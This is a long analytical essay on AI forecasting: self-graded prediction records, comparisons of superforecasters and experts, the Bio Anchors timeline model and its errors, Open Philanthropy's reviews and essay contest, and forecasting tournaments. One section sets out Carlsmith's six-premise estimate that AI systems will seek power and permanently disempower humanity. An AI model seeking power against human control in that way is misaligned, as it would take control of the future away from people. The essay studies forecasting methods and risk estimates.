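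Prediction markets let traders buy shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. Disputes over wording arise in these markets too. On Kalshi, a real-money market, a staff member decides the edge cases, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*.

A sponsor could also try to move a market's price by trading in it, and field evidence on whether that works is mixed. For *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?* (1998), Camerer placed bets of $500 and $1,000 at racetracks and then cancelled them. The bets visibly moved the odds but had almost no net effect on how other people bet. For *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?* (2025), Rasooly and Rozzi made random trades in 817 markets on Manifold and could still detect the effect on prices 60 days later, though it had partly faded. Markets with more traders were harder to move. Many questions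 about AI attract few traders, so their prices are probably among the easier ones to distort.

### An investor's report grades itself

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends each edition with about ten predictions and grades them itself a year later. Of the 69 graded so far, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits.

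Few commentators keep a complete list like this, which largely prevents them from citing only their successes. But the predictions have no probabilities attached, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or tell whether 48% is good. The authors say that most of their predictions are of unlikely events, but some clearly weren't. In 2019 they predicted that no self-driving car company would drive more than 15 million miles that year, and the leader, Waymo, drove 1.45 million. They also got one right by predicting that Nvidia's challengers would make no meaningful dent in its position.

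State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives a reason for every grade, so readers can check them. Three of the hits look generous:

| Prediction | Reason given for calling it a hit |
|---|---|
| A hybrid image model will match the record of 90.88% with a tenth of the parameters | A Google model reached 89.53%, with about a fifth of the parameters |
| An AI-generated song will enter the US top 10 or Spotify's top hits of 2024 | An earlier song "already did this", and another reached number 27 in Germany |
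| A large AI company will acquire a maker of chips for running AI models | OpenAI's chief executive was reportedly raising money, and cloud companies were building their own chips |

The image model missed both of its targets, and the authors' definition of a partial hit covers a threshold "approached but not crossed". According to a note on the chip prediction, the 2024 report broadened the wording to "acquires or builds". According to the accuracy page, however, the original wording is "never edited after publication". Downgrading all three predictions to partial hits would lower the hit rate from 48% to 43%.

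Grading on a fixed schedule can also mean grading a prediction before its outcome is fully known. One prediction was that opposition to data centres would sway some of the 2026 US elections, and the authors graded it as a partial hit before the November vote.

The misses don't clearly lean toward exaggerating AI's progress, as might be expected from an investor in AI. One missed prediction was that investment in humanoid robots would trail off, but it doubled. Through the 2024 report, with half credit counted, predictions about research scored 63% and those about investment scored 38%, although investment is the subject an investor should know best. Only four predictions concerned investment, so this difference may be chance.

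### Forecasters with and without a stake

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters are selected for their unusually accurate records in past forecasting tournaments, and most have no AI product to sell, so their poor results suggest that having no stake in AI isn't enough to make a forecaster accurate about it.

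The misses were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by July. In late 2024, over 1,000 published AI researchers were surveyed on when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

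The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, found the same pattern. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected AI to reach 33% on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed.

In April 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Todd says AI had already reached three hours that month.

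Company leaders deserve less credit than this comparison suggests. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. An error of up to a factor of three is small only when compared with an answer like 2054. Leaders also tend to make loose remarks, so graders have to decide which remarks count and what they meant. *2025 in AI predictions*, a forum post that collects such statements, also includes many overly optimistic predictions from people who don't run companies. One of them expected a score of 75% on the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, but the best score by then was 37.2%.

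The leaders' advantage may come from information, since they see unreleased models and know how much computing power they have ordered. It may also come from the period the forecasts covered. If AI progress had stalled in 2025, the superforecasters would have looked wiser than the leaders. Because almost everything sped up together over those eighteen months, the results amount to little more than a single test.

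Todd's account of his own mistakes suggests that they came more from method than from motive, since a disinterested forecaster could easily make them too. He was more bullish than most, yet in 2025 he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. He had been unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line. On a steady exponential path, a model takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as it does to go from 10% to 20%.

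Todd also has a stake in the verdict. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and many people accused him of falling for company hype. He concludes in his review that he was too cautious. He does publish his embarrassing figures, including the 7% chance he gave AI of solving a major open mathematics problem by the end of 2027.

The most bullish group can also change while everyone's stake stays the same. By April 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2037 for the public. Superforecasters may have updated faster once they had seen more evidence.

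Hiring forecasters with nothing to gain is therefore not enough to get a credible AI forecast. Their independence removes one source of error, but other errors were much larger over this period.

### Waiting for the 2026 results

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran the survey again for 2026 and closed it on January 25. The questions are about the situation on December 31, so the final results aren't in. Some forecasts published at the time already look low.

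On January 14, Cotra predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have $110 billion in combined annualised revenue in December 2026, and that models would score about 80% on FrontierMath. OpenAI and Anthropic alone were close to that revenue by July, and models had passed 80% by September. Cotra also predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours. In February, after METR measured a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra wrote that this forecast already felt much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours instead. Because the January forecast was public, Cotra could not revise it privately.

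Other predictions in the same post will be harder to grade. For example, Cotra gave a 10% chance that by the end of 2026 the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and have its progress slow by less than a quarter, but no company is likely to test this.

Lifland again makes the final decisions on the survey's outcomes, and one of the hardest concerns METR's time horizons. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* reproduces the survey's rules, under which the survey will use a new set of METR tasks if it is "a clear successor with comparable difficulty" at each task length. In November METR published a version with longer and more open-ended tasks, so Lifland has to decide whether it qualifies.

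By a rough calculation, harder tasks could change which forecasters win. The best measured horizon at the start of 2026 was 4 hours 49 minutes. If the best at the end of the year is 40 hours, horizons will have doubled about every 3.9 months. If harder tasks cut the measured figure to 20 hours, the doubling time would be about 5.8 months. The survey fits a line through a year of record-setting models, which would reduce the effect. The rules also let Lifland include models that METR tests after the year ends. The AI Futures Project uses METR's trend in its own timeline forecasts.

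## Open Philanthropy's own forecasts and their published reviews

In the AI Digest survey, one person both made forecasts and decided the outcomes. Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, had three roles. It paid for much of the research on AI risk, its staff forecast when powerful AI would arrive and how likely it was to end in catastrophe, and it invited people to criticise those forecasts. Two of the staff's reports became standard references, and much of the criticism is also public.

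### Forecasting AI from the size of the brain

Ajeya Cotra, then on the foundation's staff, released the first report in September 2020. It estimates when companies will be able to afford to train "transformative AI", AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. People usually call the report "Bio Anchors" because it uses biology to guess how much compute the training will take.

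One guess starts from the human brain. Cotra assumed that the brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second and that an AI would need ten times as many. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains that, at roughly ten operations per parameter, such an AI would have about $10^{15}$ parameters, over 5,000 times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3 had in 2020. The compute needed to train it depends on how long the AI has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. Cotra ran this calculation for short, medium and long waits, from seconds to years.

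Three other anchors use the computing a brain does while a child grows up, the amount of information in the human genome, and all the computing done by animals' nervous systems during evolution. Cotra gave the three brain-sized versions 65% of the weight and these three 25%. Epoch AI notes in a summary that she kept the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

The model then projects how fast AI developers' effective compute will grow as companies spend more, chips get cheaper, and better algorithms get more out of each operation. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives the original results as a median of about 2050 and a 15% chance by 2036.

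Cotra published her working as well as her conclusion. *Draft report on AI timelines*, her post announcing the report, links to a Python model and to a tool that showed other people's guesses for its inputs. She asked readers not to spread the key graphs on social media, because many numbers were still in flux and the conclusions were not Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". Open Philanthropy also kept a public folder of reviews.

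### The input that Cotra studied least

By early 2026, most AI forecasters thought a median in the 2050s was much too late. Scott Alexander, the blogger who had rewritten the text of AI 2027, investigated why in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*. He relied on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who had compared a later version of the model by Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson with measurements from Epoch AI.

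Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about spending and the price of chips, but they underestimated progress in algorithms. They expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year. Epoch's figure was 200%, which means a task that needed 100 units of compute one year needed only 33 the next. Overall, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold.

A simplified calculation shows how much each mistake matters. If AI needs $G$ times today's effective compute, and effective compute grows by a factor of $g$ every year, the wait is

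$$\text{years}=\frac{\log G}{\log g}$$

Alexander describes the gap in 2020 as about twelve orders of magnitude, so $G=10^{12}$. Dividing 3.6 by 1.3 gives a yearly growth factor of about 2.8 for physical compute, compared with Epoch's 3.6.

| Assumptions | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's and Davidson's | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Physical compute corrected | 4.7-fold | 18 |
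| Algorithms corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 |

The real models are more complicated (in Cotra's, growth eventually slows), but they behave in much the same way. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, its median moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra had warned readers about this input, writing that of the model's four main components, "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress." Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, had halved every 16 months. She knew of only one other attempt to measure such progress, and it mostly predated modern AI. She assumed slower progress than in the AlexNet study, partly because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for transformative AI, which nobody has yet trained.

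That adjustment was in the wrong direction. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like AlexNet's, where researchers had already made the easy gains. But the adjustment was only part of the error, because halving every 16 months, or 1.7-fold progress a year, would have cut the 22 years in the table only to 18.

### Did anyone find the error in time?

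Some critics came close. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist quoted Cotra's admission, pointed out that her forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers, and complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. But Nostalgebraist made these points almost in passing. The main objection was that the whole report depended on chips continuing to get cheaper, an issue that has mattered much less so far.

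An early reader posted a review under Cotra's announcement. The reader called the report the best thing ever written on the subject, but argued that transformative AI would probably need less compute than Cotra thought and that the requirement might fall faster than she projected.

Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety group Apollo Research, reran the model with his own inputs. The results are in Hobbhahn (2022), *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*:

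| Input or result | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn's best guess, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for better algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2–3.5 years | 1.3–1.6 years |
| AI's computing needs relative to the brain's | 10 times | About a third |
| Weight on evolution anchor | 10% | 3% |
| Weight on genome anchor | 10% | 1% |
| One-in-ten chance by | About 2032 | About 2025 |
| Median | About 2052 | About 2036 |

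Hobbhahn revised the right input in the right direction more than two years before Crox's report card. But his halving time of 1.3 to 1.6 years implies 1.5- to 1.7-fold progress a year, far below threefold. Most of the 16-year shift must have come from his other changes. He also expected chips to improve more slowly than Cotra had, and later said he had probably been wrong about that.

So open publication let outsiders find the weak input, but not its true value. To find the value, they needed measurements of algorithmic progress in language models, which hardly existed in 2020. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 review, lists three later estimates of the halving time, ranging from six to eight months. One comes from Epoch AI, whose largest donor is the same foundation, so the foundation's money helped produce the evidence against its own forecast.

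Hobbhahn also thought Cotra's model should have treated the rate of algorithmic progress as a range instead of a single number, which would not have required new data. Alexander agrees that formally testing the model over such ranges might have shown how much its results depended on this input. It would also have widened the forecast, which gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those most forecasters now favour.

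The foundation's staff revised the forecast before events made it necessary. In August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, Cotra moved her median to about 2040. Davidson's model, published in January 2023, added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

### Attacks on the method

Other critics objected to the whole approach. David Roodman, a colleague who reviewed a draft in April 2020, disliked how Cotra averaged anchors that contradict one another. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* quotes his argument that all the anchors are supposed to measure the same quantity, so a forecaster should look for the value most consistent with all of them. Suppose one anchor points to $10^{30}$ operations and another, equally uncertain, to $10^{40}$. Cotra's method gives a distribution with two humps, whereas Roodman's would multiply the two distributions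 and give a single hump at $10^{35}$, where neither original distribution peaks.

Readers replied, convincingly, that the anchors are rival hypotheses about what AI will need, and that multiplying them makes no sense if at most one can be right. This exchange could not begin until September 2022, when someone added Roodman's review to the public folder, almost two and a half years after he wrote it.

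Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, argued that brains and computers work too differently for one to tell us much about the other. He also expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander writes that no such approach has appeared, but that Yudkowsky was right that AI would probably arrive before the 2050s. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* objects more strongly that nematode worms account for over 90% of the computing in the evolution anchor, and argues that anyone who gets an answer like that should distrust the method that produced it. Alexander had already argued that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. That is true of the median, but the extreme anchors still widen the range of dates.

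The foundation had conceded some of this. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote on his blog, Cold Takes, that AI could easily come much earlier or later than the report implied, for reasons missing from the model.

### Was the answer acceptable before it was calculated?

A commenter on Alexander's post-mortem proposed a less innocent explanation, that social pressure had perhaps more or less determined which date would be respectable. In that case, if Cotra had used a higher figure for algorithms, she would have adjusted something else until the answer looked reasonable again. The commenter accused her only of the motivated reasoning that most people do most of the time, not of dishonesty.

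Alexander answered that Cotra had little room to adjust this input because there was only one study to rely on. The commenter replied that her 2022 update made about five changes, which together brought the date forward, and that none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had said these changes came mostly from further thought and conversation, not from events. The model evidently had enough adjustable parts to produce either date. That doesn't show that pressure influenced which date it produced, but it is hard to think of evidence that could rule this out.

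Another commenter, replying to *Contra Alexander's half-defence*, argued that the pressure comes earlier, because a bureaucracy that wants a long report will "somehow" assign it to a person whose sincere conclusion doesn't shock anyone. In both accounts, the alleged bias was towards late dates and low risk, although Open Philanthropy was spending money on the danger of AI.

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Yudkowsky claims that these views also controlled grants. He says the foundation's staff told him that his own organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), should expect funding decisions to rest on views like those of Cotra and her colleague Joe Carlsmith. He asked for evidence to the contrary.

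In one reply, a researcher who had worked at a university centre funded by the foundation agreed that a 30-year median was a fair summary of the foundation's view around 2020, but thought it had made little difference to technical grants, since people mostly plan for the early dates. The researcher had once asked a staff member for an opinion, but the staff member refused so that grantees wouldn't tailor their work to it. The precaution was sensible, but publishing two long reports on the same questions must have made it less effective.

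Another reply describes a confidential talk in 2018 at which advisers close to the foundation took early dates seriously but asked the audience to keep quiet, fearing that others would join the race to build AI. If this is accurate, readers in 2020 saw only part of what people around the foundation believed. The reply's writer wished that people would publish hashes of such beliefs. A forecaster with a good reason for secrecy could still preregister a forecast by publishing its hash, a short string of characters computed from the text. The hash doesn't reveal the forecast, but if the forecaster releases the text later, anyone can check that it hasn't changed.

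### Carlsmith's six premises

*Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the probability that, by 2070, AI systems will seek power in ways nobody intended and permanently end human control of the future. Carlsmith calls the numbers his own "rough, unstable" views.

He split the question into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. Multiplying them gives the chance that all six hold:

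| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can afford to build AI that is highly capable, plans and acts strategically | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making an unsafe version that still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
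| The problem grows until almost all of humanity has lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

*Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report, gives the total as roughly 5% and notes that Carlsmith raised it to more than 10% a year later.

Small changes to the premises can double the estimate because the premises are multiplied together. Raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% gives 10.4%, though no premise moves by more than 12 points. Similarly, a cautious person who sets every premise a tenth too low gets a result that is 47% too low. Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for breaking an event into many steps, hesitating to call any of them nearly certain, and so reaching a small number whatever the event is.

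### Twelve reviews beside the claim

The foundation asked people from several fields to review the draft, and published twelve of the reviews with Carlsmith's replies. *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the form it sent them, asks for a rough probability for each premise, on the grounds that even rough numbers are better than words like "plausible".

The reviewers' overall estimates ranged from far below 1% to well over 50%. The philosopher David Thorstad was near the bottom, and Nate Soares of MIRI and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led AI 2027, were near the top. Carlsmith put everyone's numbers and main objections in one public table, so readers who found his 5% estimate could also see how little the reviewers agreed about it.

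The premises make that disagreement easier to locate. Two hypothetical reviewers might each change just one of Carlsmith's probabilities. The first doubles the probability that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, to 80%, and gets a total of 10.3%. The second thinks people would nearly always regain control, so puts the fifth premise at 4% and gets a total of 0.5%. The first total is twenty times the second, but the reviewers can see which two premises they need to discuss. If they had only the totals, they might have argued about when AI will arrive, even though they agree on that.

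The shared form also influenced the reviewers. Soares objected that it lists the steps needed for disaster, which treats safety as the default if any step fails. Listing everything that has to go right would instead make disaster the default. Another reviewer raised a similar complaint and thought the framing biased Carlsmith, the reviewers and the readers towards low numbers. Reviewers can explain this in the comments, as Soares did, but the table has a column for each of Carlsmith's premises and none for a different way of dividing the problem.

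Open Philanthropy later paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, $231,000 to have 21 superforecasters review the report. They answered nearly the same questions as the first reviewers, plus one about the multiple-stage fallacy, and also forecast when human-level AI would arrive. As a group, they put the risk lower than Carlsmith had. Their estimate made one of the foundation's main causes look less urgent, and Carlsmith published it beside the earlier reviews in October 2023.

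These reviews exposed far more disagreement than an ordinary report would, but the foundation still chose whom to ask. Several reviewers belonged to the same small community as its staff, and Soares's institute was seeking its money. A reviewer who hopes for a grant has a reason to be polite, though the spread of the totals suggests that few held back much. Readers also can't know who was never invited, which is a harder problem. The foundation didn't have to publish every review it received, and one by an academic economist who works on AI was left out because the economist declined to make it public.

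Nothing obliged Carlsmith to change his estimate. He had doubled his 5% before the superforecasters' lower numbers came out. An author should not just adopt the average of his reviewers' estimates, especially when they differ by so much, and the forecast concerns 2070, so no one can yet tell who was right. But without a rule stated in advance for how the reviews would count, readers can't tell whether they influenced the foundation's view. The volunteers who criticized the AI 2027 model in detail couldn't make its authors revise it either, but unlike Carlsmith's reviewers, they had not been selected.

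### An open call with in-house judges

In 2023 the foundation tried to reach critics it didn't know by offering $225,000 for essays on either of two questions (Schukraft and Favaloro, *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, 2023). One was how likely human-level AI is by January 1, 2043. The other was, if such AI arrives by 2070, how likely humanity is to lose control of it and suffer an existential catastrophe.

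A panel of staff judged the entries, mostly by how much they changed a judge's mind. The foundation kept the judges' names secret to stop people from writing for one judge's beliefs. It published the range of the judges' views in advance, 10% to 45% on the first question and 5% to 50% on the second, which was unusually candid and useful to entrants.

Thorstad asked for outside judges, with at most one or two staff members on the panel, arguing that the foundation's staff held strong and unusual views and that like-minded groups tend to reinforce what they already think. Schukraft shared the worry about groupthink but replied that the aim was to update the foundation's thinking, which outsiders would find harder to represent. Others agreed that only the staff could know what had changed their minds.

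Both sides were right, but about contests with different purposes. In-house judges make sense if a foundation wants advice, but they do little to show outsiders that its views can survive criticism, because the people choosing the best criticism hold those views themselves.

*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports 135 entries and six winners. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won one of the two first prizes. They argued that if investors expected AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone within 30 years, they would have less reason to save, and interest rates would be high. Rates weren't high, so they concluded that either markets were badly wrong or such AI wasn't coming soon. Quintin Pope won the other first prize for arguing that human evolution is no evidence that AI will suddenly leap ahead in ability.

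Many readers were baffled by the choices. Zvi Mowshowitz had already published a rebuttal of the interest-rate essay and stood by nearly all of it. Daniel Eth thought it was obvious, without any analysis of interest rates, that markets weren't expecting human-level AI. Ted Sanders, another entrant, defended the essay, arguing that the views of people with a lot of money at stake are at least some evidence. But he was disappointed that five of the six winners addressed the danger of AI and only one addressed when it would arrive, and he said entrants should have been told if the judges cared more about danger.

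Jaime Sevilla, who runs Epoch AI, had a more technical objection to a third-prize essay by Alex Bates. The essay divided the risk into steps and combined survey answers on each, and Sevilla objected that it treated people's answers to different steps as unrelated. Suppose one person gives each of six steps a 90% chance and another gives each 20%. Multiplying each person's answers gives totals of 53% and almost zero, which average to 27%. Averaging the answers step by step first gives 55% for each step and a total of only 2.8%. The second method gives a lower total because it ignores the fact that people who are pessimistic about one step are often pessimistic about the next.

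Commenters also wanted to know what the judges had learned. The rules had listed three ways an essay could inform a judge, including by changing a probability estimate, but the announcement didn't say which essay had done which. When asked, Schukraft said that the entries had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton", and that the winners were naturally more sceptical of AI risk than the staff because the contest was looking for challenges. That only partly explains why the winners were more sceptical, since an essay arguing that AI would come sooner, or was more dangerous, than the staff believed would have challenged them just as much.

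One commenter listed Hobbhahn's critique of Bio Anchors among the work that had deserved more attention. Hobbhahn had planned to submit it to an earlier competition by the Future Fund, which collapsed. The critique was recent enough for this competition, but it isn't clear that he entered. It had identified the input that turned out to matter most in the foundation's best-known forecast. When the winners were announced, it had received one comment on the forum where most of the winning entries appeared.

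The foundation gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risk, which it called "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". It had not paid for the tournament, but two months after the tournament ended, it had recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later work. The foundation disclosed these grants in a footnote to the prize announcement.

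## Forecasts of distant risks that cannot yet be scored

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which won the foundation's $75,000 prize, from June to October 2022. The institute was trying to find out whom to believe about distant risks when forecasts cannot be scored for decades. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in relevant subjects. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about dangers to humanity by 2100. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that participants worked through four stages, with incentives both to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

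The institute hoped to use accuracy on the short-run questions to judge the long-run forecasts. If the people who were most accurate about 2025 also tended to share a view of 2100, that view would deserve more weight, whoever had paid for the tournament.

### Thirty-eight outcomes by mid-2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each gave to what AI actually achieved:

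| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

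The experts expected faster technological change in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. This may be partly why the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The two groups both did far better than a comparison sample of educated members of the public.

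However, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than extending the trend. The institute notes that the questions favored these rules, because many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

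### A good record and a view of 2100

The institute then compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A good record on these questions therefore didn't show whose long-range view to trust.

Thirty-eight questions can support only part of that conclusion. Scores on so few questions are partly luck, which weakens the measured correlation between scores and beliefs about risk. Suppose that lasting skill accounts for a quarter of the variation in people's scores, and that the true correlation between skill and belief about risk is 0.3. The correlation in the data would then be about $0.3\times\sqrt{0.25}=0.15$. With 169 people, chance alone can move a correlation by about 0.15 in either direction, so an analysis of the tournament would miss this link about half the time. It would almost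 certainly have detected a true correlation of 0.6. On these assumptions, the result rules out a strong link but not a modest one.

Many of the questions also did little to separate good forecasters from bad ones. If one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 3%, and it doesn't happen, their squared errors differ by 0.0008. On the Olympiad question, where the event did happen, forecasts of 2.3% and 8.6% have squared errors of 0.95 and 0.84. That difference is about 150 times as large, so a few surprises can decide the ranking.

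On AI alone, a reader might reasonably favour the experts. The four outcomes in the table probably had the same main cause, unexpectedly fast progress in language models. Counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts by a factor of between two and four. If they had been independent, the experts would have given the combination about 65 times the probability that superforecasters did. But the outcomes are evidence about the speed of AI progress, and someone can expect fast progress while thinking that people will keep AI under control.

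Beliefs about 2100 are also hard to measure. In a survey the institute published in 2023, people who were asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median answer of 5%. When the question asked for odds of "1 in X" and offered examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. If the question had been about next year, researchers could soon have checked the outcomes of similar questions to see which format was less reliable.

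The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI, exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. This question uses one person's opinion as a substitute for an outcome, and researchers have also tried using the opinions of a group.

### Predicting the other team

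*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with strong records into two teams and paying each person for getting close to the other team's median forecast, which can be done without waiting for the event. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if all the forecasters expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

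Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that would soon have answers. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people to forecast ten outcomes for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group competed for accuracy prizes, another competed to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a random draw. In a preregistered comparison, the first two groups were almost equally accurate and both beat the control group. On a secondary measure, which scored each person's whole range of estimates, the group predicting the panel did slightly worse than the group predicting the outcomes, a statistically significant difference.

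The test was easier than the problem the method is meant to solve. The 17 superforecasters in the study were competing for prizes for accuracy about real outcomes. If they were the panel, as seems likely, the people trying to match them were predicting forecasts that would be checked against the facts. For a question about 2100, each team can only try to match the other team's forecasts, which can't yet be checked.

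A second study came closer to those conditions. In the summer of 2020, about two dozen forecasters in two separate teams predicted American deaths from COVID-19, with and without each of 13 policies such as a mask mandate. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the official count was almost 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, and the count had reached 317,000 by the end of September. The 2020 count was within the forecasters' stated range, so that miss was not extreme. But the study shows that two teams can agree closely on one part of a problem while sharing a sizeable error on another.

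The paper's own model explains how a shared error survives. Suppose a forecaster cares about matching the truth, $\theta$, with weight $\alpha$, and about matching the others' average forecast, $\bar f$, with weight $\pi$, which grows with the prize. The best forecast to submit is then

$$f=\frac{\alpha\,E[\theta]+\pi\,E[\bar f]}{\alpha+\pi}$$

where $E$ means the forecaster's best guess. Karger and colleagues assume that everyone's information is unbiased, so the best guess of the truth and the best guess of the others' average are the same number, and honesty pays. Now suppose that all the information points to a date $x$ that is $b$ years too early. If nobody notices, everyone submits $x$, the teams agree and they collect their prizes. If one forecaster does notice, that person's best guess of the truth is $x+b$, but the others will still say $x$, so the best forecast to submit is

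$$f=x+\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\pi}\,b$$

If a forecaster cares nine times as much about the prize as about the truth, and privately expects 2050 while everyone else says 2040, they should submit 2041. A bias that everyone shares therefore survives reciprocal scoring, and a bigger prize gives a lone dissenter more reason to hide their disagreement.

Karger and colleagues propose recruiting people with strong records, whom others will expect to be unbiased. But in 2022 superforecasters, who had such records, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the Olympiad standard by 2025. There is also some evidence that the incentive to conform affects what people report. Of 19 forecasters in the COVID-19 study who answered a later survey, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the difference averaged only 15%.

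The 2022 tournament also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that those who did this best gave much lower risk estimates. Among superforecasters, the best fifth put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4% and the worst fifth at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that people who can predict their opponents' views probably understand their arguments best.

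That is possible, but people often assume that others think as they do, so in a group where most estimates are low, someone with a low estimate would predict the others well without understanding anybody's argument. The pattern also doesn't seem to be general. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about computers that might have experiences, tested about 50 correlations between skill at predicting peers and beliefs about the subject. Four were statistically significant. If the tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least four about a quarter of the time.

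### Eight weeks of argument between two camps

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. Over eight weeks they read background material, argued online and in video calls, and looked for the sources of their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

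At the start, the median worried participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.10%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%, and many participants said the arguments weren't what had moved them. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, because each side could summarise the other's case well.

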